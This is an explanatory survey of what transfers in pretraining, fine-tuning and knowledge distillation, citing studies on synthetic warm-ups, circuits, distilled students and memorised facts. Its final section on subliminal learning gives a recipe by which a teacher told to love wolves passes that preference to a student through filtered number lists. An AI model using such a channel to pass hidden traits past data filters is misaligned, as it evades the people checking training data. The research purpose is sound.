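In vision transformers that started with pretrained weights, the early layers attended to both nearby and distant parts of the image. Networks that started with only the statistics of those weights did not learn to attend locally, because they had too few medical images to learn from. ImageNet pretraining therefore probably helped by teaching the networks to compare neighbouring parts of an image, a reusable ability much more general than recognising cats or lorries.

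These image experiments are now mainly of historical interest. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and the four designs in the main medical comparison had only 22 to 29 million parameters. Research on the general question has since moved to language models, where there are fewer direct follow-ups to the tests for a shared basin. Hitit and colleagues averaged a dozen fine-tuned language models without ruining the result, which is consistent with a shared basin. But an average also stays close to the original model, so this doesn't show that the line between any two fine-tuned models is free of barriers.

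### Old detectors and new ones

We can't tell from whole-layer measurements whether an individual detector survived. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) examined individual channels, each a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For each channel, they repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to activate the channel as strongly as possible. They did this before and after fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained network on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces.

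Some face detectors clearly developed from existing detectors. ImageNet contains many animal faces, and fine-tuning often slightly adjusted the detectors for parts of those faces to suit human faces. In the lowest layers, channels mostly kept their patterns and changed only the colours they responded to.

Other face detectors seemed new. In a separate run, several appeared after only 100 to 600 training images, in channels that had rarely shown similar patterns before. Szabó and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned them during fine-tuning. Even these channels usually kept the scale of their repeating patterns, so a channel that had responded to small details still did.

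This evidence is qualitative, and the researchers warn that people easily read meaning into ambiguous pictures. An image that strongly activates a channel shows only one of the things the channel responds to, so a detector that looks new may already have existed in a weaker form. But a mixture of old and new detectors fits the other image results well. A single fine-tuning run can reuse early features, adapt some later ones and replace others.

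### Learning to summarise from nonsense

Language models allow a more radical test, because researchers can remove all the content from the pretraining data. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) made up 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aaa" and "baa", and drew them at random to form sentences. The resulting documents contained no facts, grammar or meaning. They pretrained T5-small on 100,000 examples of simple operations on these documents, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence with a certain keyword. They then fine-tuned it to write summaries.

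The table shows how much the words in the model's summaries overlap with those in human summaries (ROUGE-1, where higher is better). The two news datasets had only 10,000 training examples each, to make the effect of pretraining easier to see.

| Pretraining of T5-small | News (CNN/Daily Mail) | News (XSum) | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.86 | 15.49 | 10.17 | 4.02 |
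| 21 operations on nonsense | 35.23 | 20.36 | 15.72 | 39.10 |
| The same operations on Wikipedia | 34.06 | 22.27 | 19.16 | 38.57 |
| Standard T5 pretraining | 39.38 | 29.18 | 24.73 | 37.50 |
| Restoring hidden words and copying the rest, on nonsense | 34.50 | 20.76 | 11.78 | 36.22 |
| Restoring hidden words only, on nonsense | 10.15 | 16.12 | 15.07 | 20.39 |

On CNN/Daily Mail and the basketball reports, pretraining with operations on nonsense text produced an average of 95% of the gain from standard pretraining. On the other two datasets, which have shorter summaries, it produced 37%. Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of pretraining's benefit may come from a better starting point for training rather than from knowledge transfer.

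This conclusion depends on a narrow idea of knowledge. The last two rows differ mainly in whether the model has to copy the visible text, and without copying, nearly all the benefit for the two news datasets disappears. News summaries often repeat sentences from the article, so a model that has learned to copy has learned something useful about summarising, even if it has learned nothing about the news. Krishna and colleagues also tried a pointer-generator, a network with a built-in way to copy words from its input. Pretraining it on the operations raised its CNN/Daily Mail score only from 29.68 to 29.82, as one would expect if T5 had mainly learned to copy.

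But copying can't explain every gain from pretraining. In another pretraining task, the model had to produce the second half of a nonsense document from the first half, which is impossible because the halves are unrelated. It did not help with CNN/Daily Mail, but it raised the score for basketball reports from 4.02 to 33.65. The model may have learned something general, such as how to produce long outputs made of sentences, or its weights may have become easier to train.

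*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) gives more evidence that weight statistics matter. Random starting weights with the same mean and spread as synthetically pretrained weights kept more than 70% of the benefit of synthetic pretraining on two tasks, one of them news summarisation. On average, they gave 39% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. The scale of the weights therefore seems to have mattered much more here than in most of the medical comparisons.

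### Warming up on stacks and automata

More recently, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) briefly trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting symbols or matching brackets, before ordinary language pretraining. This warm-up made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the data in their larger tests, but it improved later performance on text, code and mathematics. On C4, a large collection of web text, models given the warm-up needed only 55% of the usual text to reach the same loss. The improvements persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

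Jiang and colleagues tested simpler explanations for why pretraining on artificial data helps small transformers. On a task of finding one item among 30, pretraining on matched brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols in the best pretraining data for each task reduced performance to that of a network with random initial weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer or adding random noise to them also greatly reduced accuracy. Training a network to focus its attention more sharply, without the artificial data, did not reproduce the gains. The benefit on these tasks therefore depended on a precise arrangement of weights that the network had learned from structure in the data.

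The networks also learned things that hurt their performance after transfer, so transferring part of a network can work better than transferring all of it. After pretraining on removing duplicates from a list, a model that kept all its weights found the right item 18.9% of the time. Keeping only the attention layers and giving the feedforward layers new random weights raised this to 88.9%.

Jiang and colleagues also combined the attention layers of that model with the feedforward layers of another, which they had pretrained on a cellular automaton (a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule). They then trained all the weights of the combined network on four tasks. Its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 57.4% from a random start, 80.6% with the attention layers alone and 62.0% with the whole second model. Parts from two models can therefore work well together as a starting point. But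 the training let the parts adapt to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that either part would have worked in the new network without it.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a richer kind of automaton. In each sequence, a different small random neural network sets the rule by which a 12-by-12 grid changes. To predict what comes next, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by about 4% to 6% in models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. It worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

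That comparison is less surprising given that both models later trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text, from which they would have learned most of what the warm-up text contained anyway. Training on the automata taught the model something it would otherwise have learned more slowly.

Lee and colleagues suggest that this is the ability to infer a rule from context. After the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern as randomly initialised models did. This search is half of what an induction head does. Random models have few such heads, so the ratio makes the change look large. The researchers also did not remove these heads to see how much of the benefit depended on them. But replacing the attention weights with random ones did more harm than doing the same to any other component. The warm-up also beat a starting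 point that imitated only simple statistics of trained attention layers.

The two groups disagree about which layers hold the useful part. Lee and colleagues found that on web text, the feedforward weights from the warm-up did more harm than good. Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only the feedforward layers worked better than keeping only the attention layers for natural language, but worse for pure code. The groups used different artificial data and models, so there may be no general answer. It is too early to say that reasoning transfers through attention while facts stay in the feedforward layers.

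### What can move when the content is absent?

The artificial data contains no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general. It could be a procedure such as copying, a tendency to detect certain relationships, or a better scale for the weights. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues tried to narrow this down with closely matched tasks in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026).

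The warm-up data listed operations on a stack, a memory that removes the newest item first. After "add A, add B, remove one, add C", the stack contains A and C. The model had to predict the final contents, which requires tracking the memory through the whole sequence. For comparison, the researchers used the same operations on a queue, which removes the oldest item first and so ends with B and C.

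After ordinary pretraining on text, the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several facts. In a model with 135 million parameters, the stack warm-up improved the score on one set of questions by 3.9 points out of 100. The model improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that required it to compare or combine independent facts. The queue warm-up made the results worse than no warm-up. All these models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so a general improvement in language modelling can't explain the difference.

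Shinnick and colleagues repeated the test of weight statistics on an artificial task in which the model follows a chain of up to four links. Shuffled weights, and random weights with the same average and spread, did somewhat better than an ordinary random start but much worse than the intact weights. Weight statistics account for part of the benefit, and how much depends on the task. These results are compatible with the 2022 result on summarisation because the tasks differ in how precise a mechanism they need.

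The order of training also mattered. The stack data helped most when it came before language pretraining, less in the middle, and not at all on average when it came afterwards. The early training seems to influence how the model learns from text, since the model should have been able to acquire a finished skill later too. However, training on stacks at the end might also damage abilities that the questions require. In either case, part of what transfers is an effect on later learning, which one could not extract from the warmed-up model as a separate part.

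All these models are small. Shinnick and colleagues used at most 360 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues went up to 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text. Lee and colleagues found that the benefit persisted as models grew, but they point out that nobody has tested the method on the trillions of tokens used for the most capable models. A warm-up might matter less at that scale, since a model could learn the same procedures from so much text.

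### What fine-tuning changes inside

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied what fine-tuning does to a mechanism that a model already has. They looked at how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a list of which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did this better, even though arithmetic is unrelated to the task.

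The researchers identified the circuit that performs the task in the original model and found that largely the same circuit performs it in the fine-tuned versions. They then copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, one group of components at a time, to see which groups improved its answers. The improvement came mainly from components that handle the position of the correct object. Fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism rather than replacing it. Copying activations was possible because the fine-tuned models started from the original's weights and still encode information in much the same form.

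A model can also keep an ability that fine-tuning seems to have removed. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small models with well-understood abilities, such as counting how often a letter occurs. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. It usually added a small change, which the researchers call a "wrapper", that affected how or whether the model used the ability. When they fine-tuned the models again on a task that needed the hidden ability, it returned after only a few examples.

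This agrees with what Michaud and colleagues found in pruned networks, where a lost skill could return after a little retraining. But wrappers may not be typical of every model. Jain and colleagues worked mostly with small models and artificial tasks, and the new face detectors in Szabó and colleagues' network suggest that fine-tuning on a large, unfamiliar dataset can also build new features.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared large language models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025). Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed, across seven training algorithms and ten models. Training only those weights, with the rest frozen, gave almost the same model and about the same accuracy. Runs with different random seeds or different training data changed sets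 of weights that overlapped more than chance would predict.

### Why a small change doesn't locate the knowledge

The new skill may not be contained in just the few weights that changed. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is still 350 million, and the changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. These changes were sparse but had almost full rank, so they could affect nearly every direction in a layer. For instance, a change to only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of the entries but can have rank 4,096. LoRA does roughly the reverse, because its change has a low rank but may alter every entry.

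The count also depends on how precisely a computer stores the weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If training adjusts a weight of 1 by 0.1%, the stored weight stays the same. Some weights that seem untouched may therefore have received updates too small to register.

Even an exact count would not show where the knowledge is, because a changed weight may only control an ability that the other weights provide. Take a network that computes both the sum and the product of two numbers and gives the output

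g × (a + b) + (1 − g) × (a × b)

With g = 1, the input (3, 4) gives 7. If fine-tuning changes g to 0, the output is 12. Changing this one number makes the network multiply, but g contains nothing about multiplication. The same change would not make another network multiply if that network had never learned to.

Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment is an example of this. The student had learned the shape of a 3 in its other weights, and the single bias the researchers raised contained no information about that shape.

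A large change in the weights is no better a guide. In the two-unit network whose hidden layer mixed tasks A and B, the rewriting altered every weight but left the output the same for every input. The size of a change measures how far the weights moved, but the effect depends on the weights that did not move. Mukherjee and colleagues' frozen-weight experiment shows that a small set of weights is enough to produce the new behaviour in that model. Finding out what those weights contain would require another test, such as making the same changes in a model that lacks the underlying ability.

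## What does distillation pass from teacher to student?

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs. The student usually starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from an existing network's weights. It may also differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

### The loss and the temperature

The standard loss has two parts:

L = (1 − a) × CE(y, s) + a × T² × KL(t_T || s_T)

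The first part, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true label y. The second uses the KL divergence to measure how far the student's probabilities, s_T, are from the teacher's, t_T. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching the label and matching the teacher. The temperature T controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the possible answers.

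A classifier first computes a score z for each answer, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

In normal use, T is 1. The table shows what a higher temperature does to a teacher's logits for a photograph of a cat.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.947 | 0.569 |
| Fox | 2 | 0.047 | 0.269 |
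| Rabbit | 0 | 0.006 | 0.163 |

The order of the answers stays the same, but the wrong answers now have far more influence on training. Suppose a student's logits are 5 for "cat", 0 for "fox" and 2 for "rabbit", so it gives "cat" the same probability as the teacher does but swaps the other two. Its cross-entropy with the true label is 0.055, the same as the teacher's. The distillation term, T² × KL, is 0.08 at T = 1 and 0.85 at T = 4, so training at the higher temperature pushes the student much harder to correct the swap. The factor T² compensates for the gradient of the KL divergence, which shrinks as the temperature rises, by roughly 1/T² when T is large.

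### Similarity, smoothing or less noise?

The usual explanation for why distillation works, which goes back to Hinton and colleagues, is that the teacher's small probabilities show which classes it treats as similar, information that a plain label lacks. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns a photograph of a cat 72% for cat, 20% for fox, 6% for dog and 2% for rabbit. The student learns from these probabilities that this cat looks rather like a fox.

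Their review also covers two explanations that don't depend on similarity. One is regularisation, which means keeping the student from becoming overconfident or fitting quirks of its training set. Label smoothing can do this without a teacher by taking a little probability from the true label and spreading it equally over the other classes.

Soft labels are also less noisy than ordinary ones. Suppose 70% of people would read a badly written digit as a 1 and 30% as a 7. One person's label puts the probability of a 1 at either 100% or 0%, so its average squared error is 0.21. A teacher that outputs 65% has a squared error of 0.0025, but one that outputs 10% has a squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the label. The best teacher is therefore the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, and Fang and colleagues stress that this need not be the most accurate teacher.

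They also interpret the loss in Bayesian terms, with the true labels as the data and the teacher's predictions supplying a prior, the expectations held before seeing the data. If T is 1 and the teacher counts twice as much as the label (a = 2/3), each image in effect has three labels. One is the true label, cat, and the other two come from the teacher, split into 1.44 for cat, 0.40 for fox, 0.12 for dog and 0.04 for rabbit. The interpretation explains what the loss does with the teacher's probabilities, but it would be equally valid if those probabilities were poor.

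In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested whether label smoothing could account for the benefit. They varied how much data the students received relative to the amount the teacher had learned from. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, with gains in percentage points.

| Student's share of data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
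|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues reject the smoothing explanation on this evidence. The result is convincing for small datasets, where the teacher's probabilities can pass on some of what it learned from the many images the student never sees. Smoothing the student's own labels can't do this. But the smoothing explanation was originally about students with as much data as their teachers, and for them distillation still does better, but by much less. The table also doesn't rule out the noise explanation, because spreading probability equally over the wrong classes doesn't make a label more realistic.

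The small probabilities in the teacher's soft labels matter. When the researchers kept only the teacher's top answer, distillation helped less, especially on small datasets.

### Better students that copy less

If a student acquires what its teacher knows, it should also give the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students on the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels, then measured how often the student's top answer matched the teacher's. This agreement is one measure of fidelity, which is separate from accuracy, or how often the student is right.

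Two networks can agree on most inputs just because both are usually right. If one is right on 75% of inputs and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well students agreed with a teacher that had not taught them. These students often agreed with that teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

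In an easy case, distillation produced an almost perfect copy of the teacher. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. With enough extra images, a student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

The result was different for a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100. The teacher and student again had the same architecture, and the researchers added artificial images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100. As they added more images, the student agreed with the teacher more often on the test set, though agreement stayed below 80%. With little data, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, but copying the teacher more closely lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. Some of the student's advantage therefore came from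 copying imperfectly, because an exact copy cannot be more accurate than the original.

Copying the teacher helps the student more when the teacher is much better than the student could become on its own. When three networks together served as the teacher, the extra images again raised the student's fidelity to the teacher, and this time the student's accuracy also rose slightly.

### Capacity, data or optimisation?

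Limited capacity cannot explain why the ResNet-56 student failed to match its teacher, because the teacher's weights would have given a perfect match. Making the student larger than the networks in a combined teacher also had very little effect on how closely it matched the teacher.

Which of the teacher's outputs the student sees, and how many, explains little of the gap between student and teacher. Stanton and colleagues compared many ways of varying the training images, using a teacher that combined five networks. Ordinary crops and flips at T = 4 produced 84.5% agreement, and the best alternative, blending pairs of images, produced 86%. They also trained teachers on one half of CIFAR-100. Students that learned from the teachers' outputs on the other half agreed with them more than students that reused the teachers' half, but were less accurate. Their agreement with the teachers still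 reached only about 85%.

The remaining possibility is that optimisation fails to find a student that matches the teacher. If so, the student should disagree with the teacher even on the images used for distillation, and it did. When the two had the same architecture and the images were highly varied, they agreed on only 60% of the training data. Yet training on these images produced better agreement on test images than training on some less varied sets. More varied images give the student more information about the teacher, but they are also harder to fit.

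The researchers then studied a smaller network, ResNet-20. Student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The researchers also started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way towards the teacher still disagreed with it a great deal after training. One that started 37.5% of the way there reached almost 100% agreement, because it ended in the same basin of the loss as the teacher.

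Starting a student from the teacher's initial random weights did not help it match the teacher. The two agreed on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% when the student started from different random weights. Students also matched their teachers poorly on ImageNet and in text classification. Shared starting weights matter far more in subliminal learning, which the next section covers.

### Inherited weaknesses

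A student that often disagrees with its teacher may still inherit some of its peculiarities. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by comparing distilled students with independent students, which had the same architecture but learned only from labels. The paper uses three distillation methods. The first trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, and the second trains it to match the teacher's features in a middle layer. The third, a contrastive method, moves the student's features for an image closer to the teacher's and away from the teacher's features for other classes.

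One test concerned localisation, meaning which part of an image a network relies on. The researchers made heat maps of these regions for 5,000 images and checked whether the distilled student's map or an independent student's map was closer to the teacher's. The distilled student's map was closer more often than chance with all three distillation methods, though only slightly more often when the method matched middle-layer features. As a control, they compared two independent students, each of which should be closer about half the time.

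Another test used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a particular network misclassify them. Of the images that fooled a ResNet50 teacher, 44.2% also fooled an independent ResNet18 student, and 48% to 52% fooled the distilled students. The effect is small but seems specific to the teacher, because in a pair of VGG networks, another image architecture, adversarial images made for an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often.

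The clearest result is for colour. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, after which it gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher and 82.1% for a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities, although the second student's training images had no altered colours. That student's score was considerably lower when its teacher had not trained on altered colours, so distillation alone does not explain the improvement.

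Students can inherit unfairness in the same way. A student trained to classify gender from faces did about equally well for all racial groups. Distillation from a more accurate teacher that did badly on one group raised the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy for that group rose less.

What a student inherits from its teacher depends on their architectures. Adversarial images that fooled a vision transformer fooled its convolutional student no more often than they fooled an independently trained convolutional network. Colour invariance also transferred less well when the teacher was a transformer.

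On ordinary ImageNet photographs, distillation hardly increased agreement with the teacher, as Stanton and colleagues had found on CIFAR. But students trained without distillation already agreed with the teacher on at least 75% of those images. Agreement had more room to rise on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as pictures reduced to outlines, where some distillation methods raised it from 12% to at least 30% for one pair of networks. Tests on familiar images can therefore miss much of what a student learns from its teacher.

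### Why a few outputs can reveal the rest

It may seem odd that a teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs reveal how it would respond to altered colours. A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher computes

z = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5

and answers "yes" whenever z is positive. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), z is 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so the labels are yes, yes and no.

A student trained only on these labels might learn z = 0.5 − x2, which gets all three right but doesn't use x1. On the input (−1, 0), it outputs "yes" and the teacher outputs "no". A student trained on the values of z has three equations for its two weights and constant. The only solution is the teacher's weights and constant, so the student will match the teacher on every input, including those outside its training data. Soft labels are enough for this, because with two possible answers z equals T × ln(p/(1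 − p)).

Ojha and colleagues suggest that something similar, though less exact, happens in deep networks. They trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it using only the grey ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the regions that teacher and student assign to each class was 0.67 for a student that matched the teacher's probabilities and 0.42 for an independent student. The distilled student also recognised coloured digits better than the independent one.

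### Memories that leak

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) found that a student can often learn random facts that are missing from its training data. They trained teachers to memorise random labels for random inputs, gave students the teachers' soft labels for some of those inputs, and tested the students on the rest. The result is surprising because random facts do not follow from one another, whereas someone who learns the rule for addition can work out a sum they have never seen.

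In the simplest case, teacher and student are linear models with 1,600 weights each. The teacher can memorise about 3,100 random labels. If it memorises 2,000 and the student is trained on its logits for 80% of them, those logits give 1,600 equations for the student's 1,600 weights. Solving them can recover the teacher's weights, so the student also gets the other 400 labels right. In the experiment, accuracy on the examples left out of the student's training reached 99% when the student had almost exactly this 80% share. With fewer examples, the student did only somewhat better than chance on those left out.

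Behrens and Zdeborová then trained small transformers on sums modulo 113. One teacher saw 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers stopped training it after it had memorised them but before it had found the rule. At T = 10, its students could reach 100% accuracy on sums that the teacher had memorised but that were missing from their own data. On sums the teacher had not memorised, they did as badly as the teacher. At T = 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as hard ones, students with enough data found the rule and surpassed the teacher, which suggests that copying the teacher closely had kept the T = 10 students from learning a rule that the labels alone could have taught them.

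The leak also appeared in GPT-2. The teacher learned to classify 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the soft labels correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the remaining sequences, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The teacher and students all started from pretrained weights, so this test doesn't show how much would leak to a student that started from random weights.

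These results suggest that the small probabilities also carry information about the teacher's own function. The classes were random, so no class resembled another, yet setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero reduced accuracy on the missing examples. Since the teachers in these tests had only synthetic data to learn, it is unclear how much information would leak from a model that has learned facts and general rules together.

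### Does closer copying make a better student?

Lanzillotta and colleagues studied students that had the same architecture as their teacher but less training data. In contrast to Stanton and colleagues, they found that the more distillation increased a student's fidelity (its agreement with the teacher) compared with training on labels, the more it increased the student's accuracy.

Part of this correlation is nearly automatic. If a teacher is right 74% of the time, a student whose accuracy rises from 35% to 61% will almost certainly agree with it more often, whatever caused the improvement. But the results are compatible with those of Stanton and colleagues. A student with little data can learn much from a teacher that has seen more, but copying the teacher exactly adds little if the student already has the same data and architecture.

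The evidence from language models looks less favourable to fidelity. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models and tested them on 19 sets of tasks. Distillation improved the mathematics results of a 0.5-billion-parameter student by 10.4%, but those of a 7-billion-parameter student by only 0.2%. Agreement with the teacher did not correlate significantly with student performance on four of the six mathematics sets or any of the eight commonsense sets. On the other two mathematics sets, the correlation was negative (−0.63 and −0.37).

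"Performance" in these correlations seems to mean improvement from distillation, since it has a correlation of −0.66 with student size in mathematics even though the larger students didn't get lower scores. If it does mean improvement, a negative correlation with agreement is less surprising, because a student that already agrees with a good teacher has little left to gain. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared improvement with the increase in agreement, while Ramesh and colleagues compared it with total agreement, so the two results do not directly conflict.

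Ramesh and colleagues also added random noise to the teacher's logits to test whether their exact values mattered. Mild noise reduced the mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-parameter student by only 3.6%. With noise five times as strong, the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. The researchers conclude that too much noise disrupts the transfer of knowledge. But noise this strong can rank many wrong words above the right one, and training on such targets would ruin a student regardless of what soft labels normally contribute. The result with mild noise is more informative because it suggests that students don't need the teacher's precise probabilities.

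Temperature had a similar effect. Students did best at T = 2, and at T = 5 the smallest one scored only 8.3% in mathematics. Stanton and colleagues point out that a very high temperature makes the logits of even unlikely answers count as much as the rest. A language model has a logit for each of many thousands of tokens, so a small student may use most of its capacity to match logits for tokens it will never need.

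### Learning from written reasoning

Developers often train students on a teacher's reasoning traces, the written steps that a language model can produce along with its answer. Ramesh and colleagues measured how closely a student's steps resembled the teacher's. Distillation made them more alike than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the resemblance did not correlate significantly with performance on any of the mathematics datasets. They conclude that students can become more accurate without preserving the teacher's way of reasoning.

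The study measured similarity with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Two valid solutions may share few words, and a copy of the teacher's solution that changes 12 to 14 may score very high. A second measure, which compares overall meaning, gave nearly the same ranking but does not check the logic either. The models also worked with texts of at most 256 tokens, much shorter than the traces that reasoning models now produce. The study is therefore better evidence that students need not repeat the teacher's wording than that they reason differently.

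Traces also leave out the student's own text, which it has to continue when in use. Fang and colleagues explain that a student usually learns to continue text written by the teacher or by people, so an early mistake of its own puts it in a situation that its training data may not contain, and further mistakes can follow. One remedy is to let the student write some of the training text and have the teacher supply probabilities for it. Ramesh and colleagues tested this along with other methods, but all of them worked about equally well on mathematics and commonsense tasks.

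### Comparing the circuits

To tell whether a student solves a task the way its teacher does, we have to look inside both. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. The models had to continue a series of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2".

The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with their average on altered texts. They kept a component in the circuit if replacing its activations reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%. In the intact teacher, the right number was roughly 450 times as probable as the last number in the text, and in the student it was roughly 40 times as probable. When the researchers removed a model's circuit, the model slightly preferred the wrong number. When they left only the circuit, each model kept about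 80% of its preference, measured as a difference in logits.

Haskins and Adams compared a teacher with its student and found that the student had lost some of the teacher's components and merged others, so it relied more heavily on the few that remained. For instance, one of the teacher's attention heads keeps track of earlier numbers in a series, and the student had no equivalent head. They found similar changes in DistilBERT, a student of BERT, and in a 4-billion-parameter student of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

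A model with half as many layers may have to combine functions whether or not it learns from a teacher. Comparing DistilGPT2 with a six-layer model trained on text alone would help separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Similarities between students and teachers are hard to interpret too. DistilBERT's developers initialized it with some of BERT's layers, and Nvidia made the smaller Llama by removing layers before distillation. Any mechanisms these students share with their teachers may have come from the inherited weights rather than from distillation.

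Students distilled from image classifiers seem to develop features like their teachers' without inheriting any weights. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured this with CKA, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their activations. Distilled students resembled the teacher more than label-trained students did, especially with little data, and they also resembled one another. In language models, however, distilled students often resembled the teacher less than label-trained students did. The researchers suspect that distillation works differently in the two kinds of model.

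### Equal outputs, different mechanisms

Distillation trains a student to match the teacher's outputs on certain inputs, but does not specify how the student should compute them. For example, a network can add two numbers modulo 113 by memorising a table of all 12,769 answers or by using a procedure for addition, and the outputs are identical. If the teacher uses the procedure, a student that has memorised the table has a distillation loss of zero, so the loss will not push it towards the procedure. A limit on the student's size might, but that pressure does not come from the teacher.

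A network's outputs sometimes determine its weights. The linear student recovered its teacher exactly, and Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers some ReLU networks. But this requires the student to have the same architecture as the teacher and match its outputs on every possible input. Most students have a different architecture, are trained on a limited set of inputs and don't fully match the teacher even on those. A pruned network, by contrast, keeps some of the original's weights.

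*Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to pass on a mechanism by rewarding a high CKA between chosen circuits in the teacher and student, as well as matching outputs. This narrows the range of solutions, but not to a single mechanism. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, so the two-unit network from the first section and its rewritten version would have a perfect CKA score, even though ablating a unit affects them differently.

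## How can a student acquire a trait its training data does not mention?

Distillation can pass on a trait that nobody would find by reading the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, without access to the teacher's probabilities, came to prefer owls too.

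Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same recipe with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 of the rest.
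4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about wolves.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

The original model said "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers, and the student in up to 50.4%, depending on the LoRA settings.

### The argument from a shared start

Cloud, Le and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights, θ0. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights to θ0 + εD, where D is the direction of the change and ε is a small positive number. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to a small change in each weight at θ0. The teacher's output differs from the original model's by about εJD.

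The student starts at θ0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error between its output and the teacher's. The difference to correct is εJD, and gradient descent converts it into a change of weights by multiplying it by the transpose of J. The step is therefore proportional to

ε JᵀJD

The inner product of this step with D shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

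D · (ε JᵀJD) = ε |JD|²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, D, on any input. It moves towards D unless D has no effect on the output for that input. If D was a gradient step that strengthened a preference for owls, a small enough student step will also strengthen that preference or leave it unchanged, even if the input is a list of numbers.

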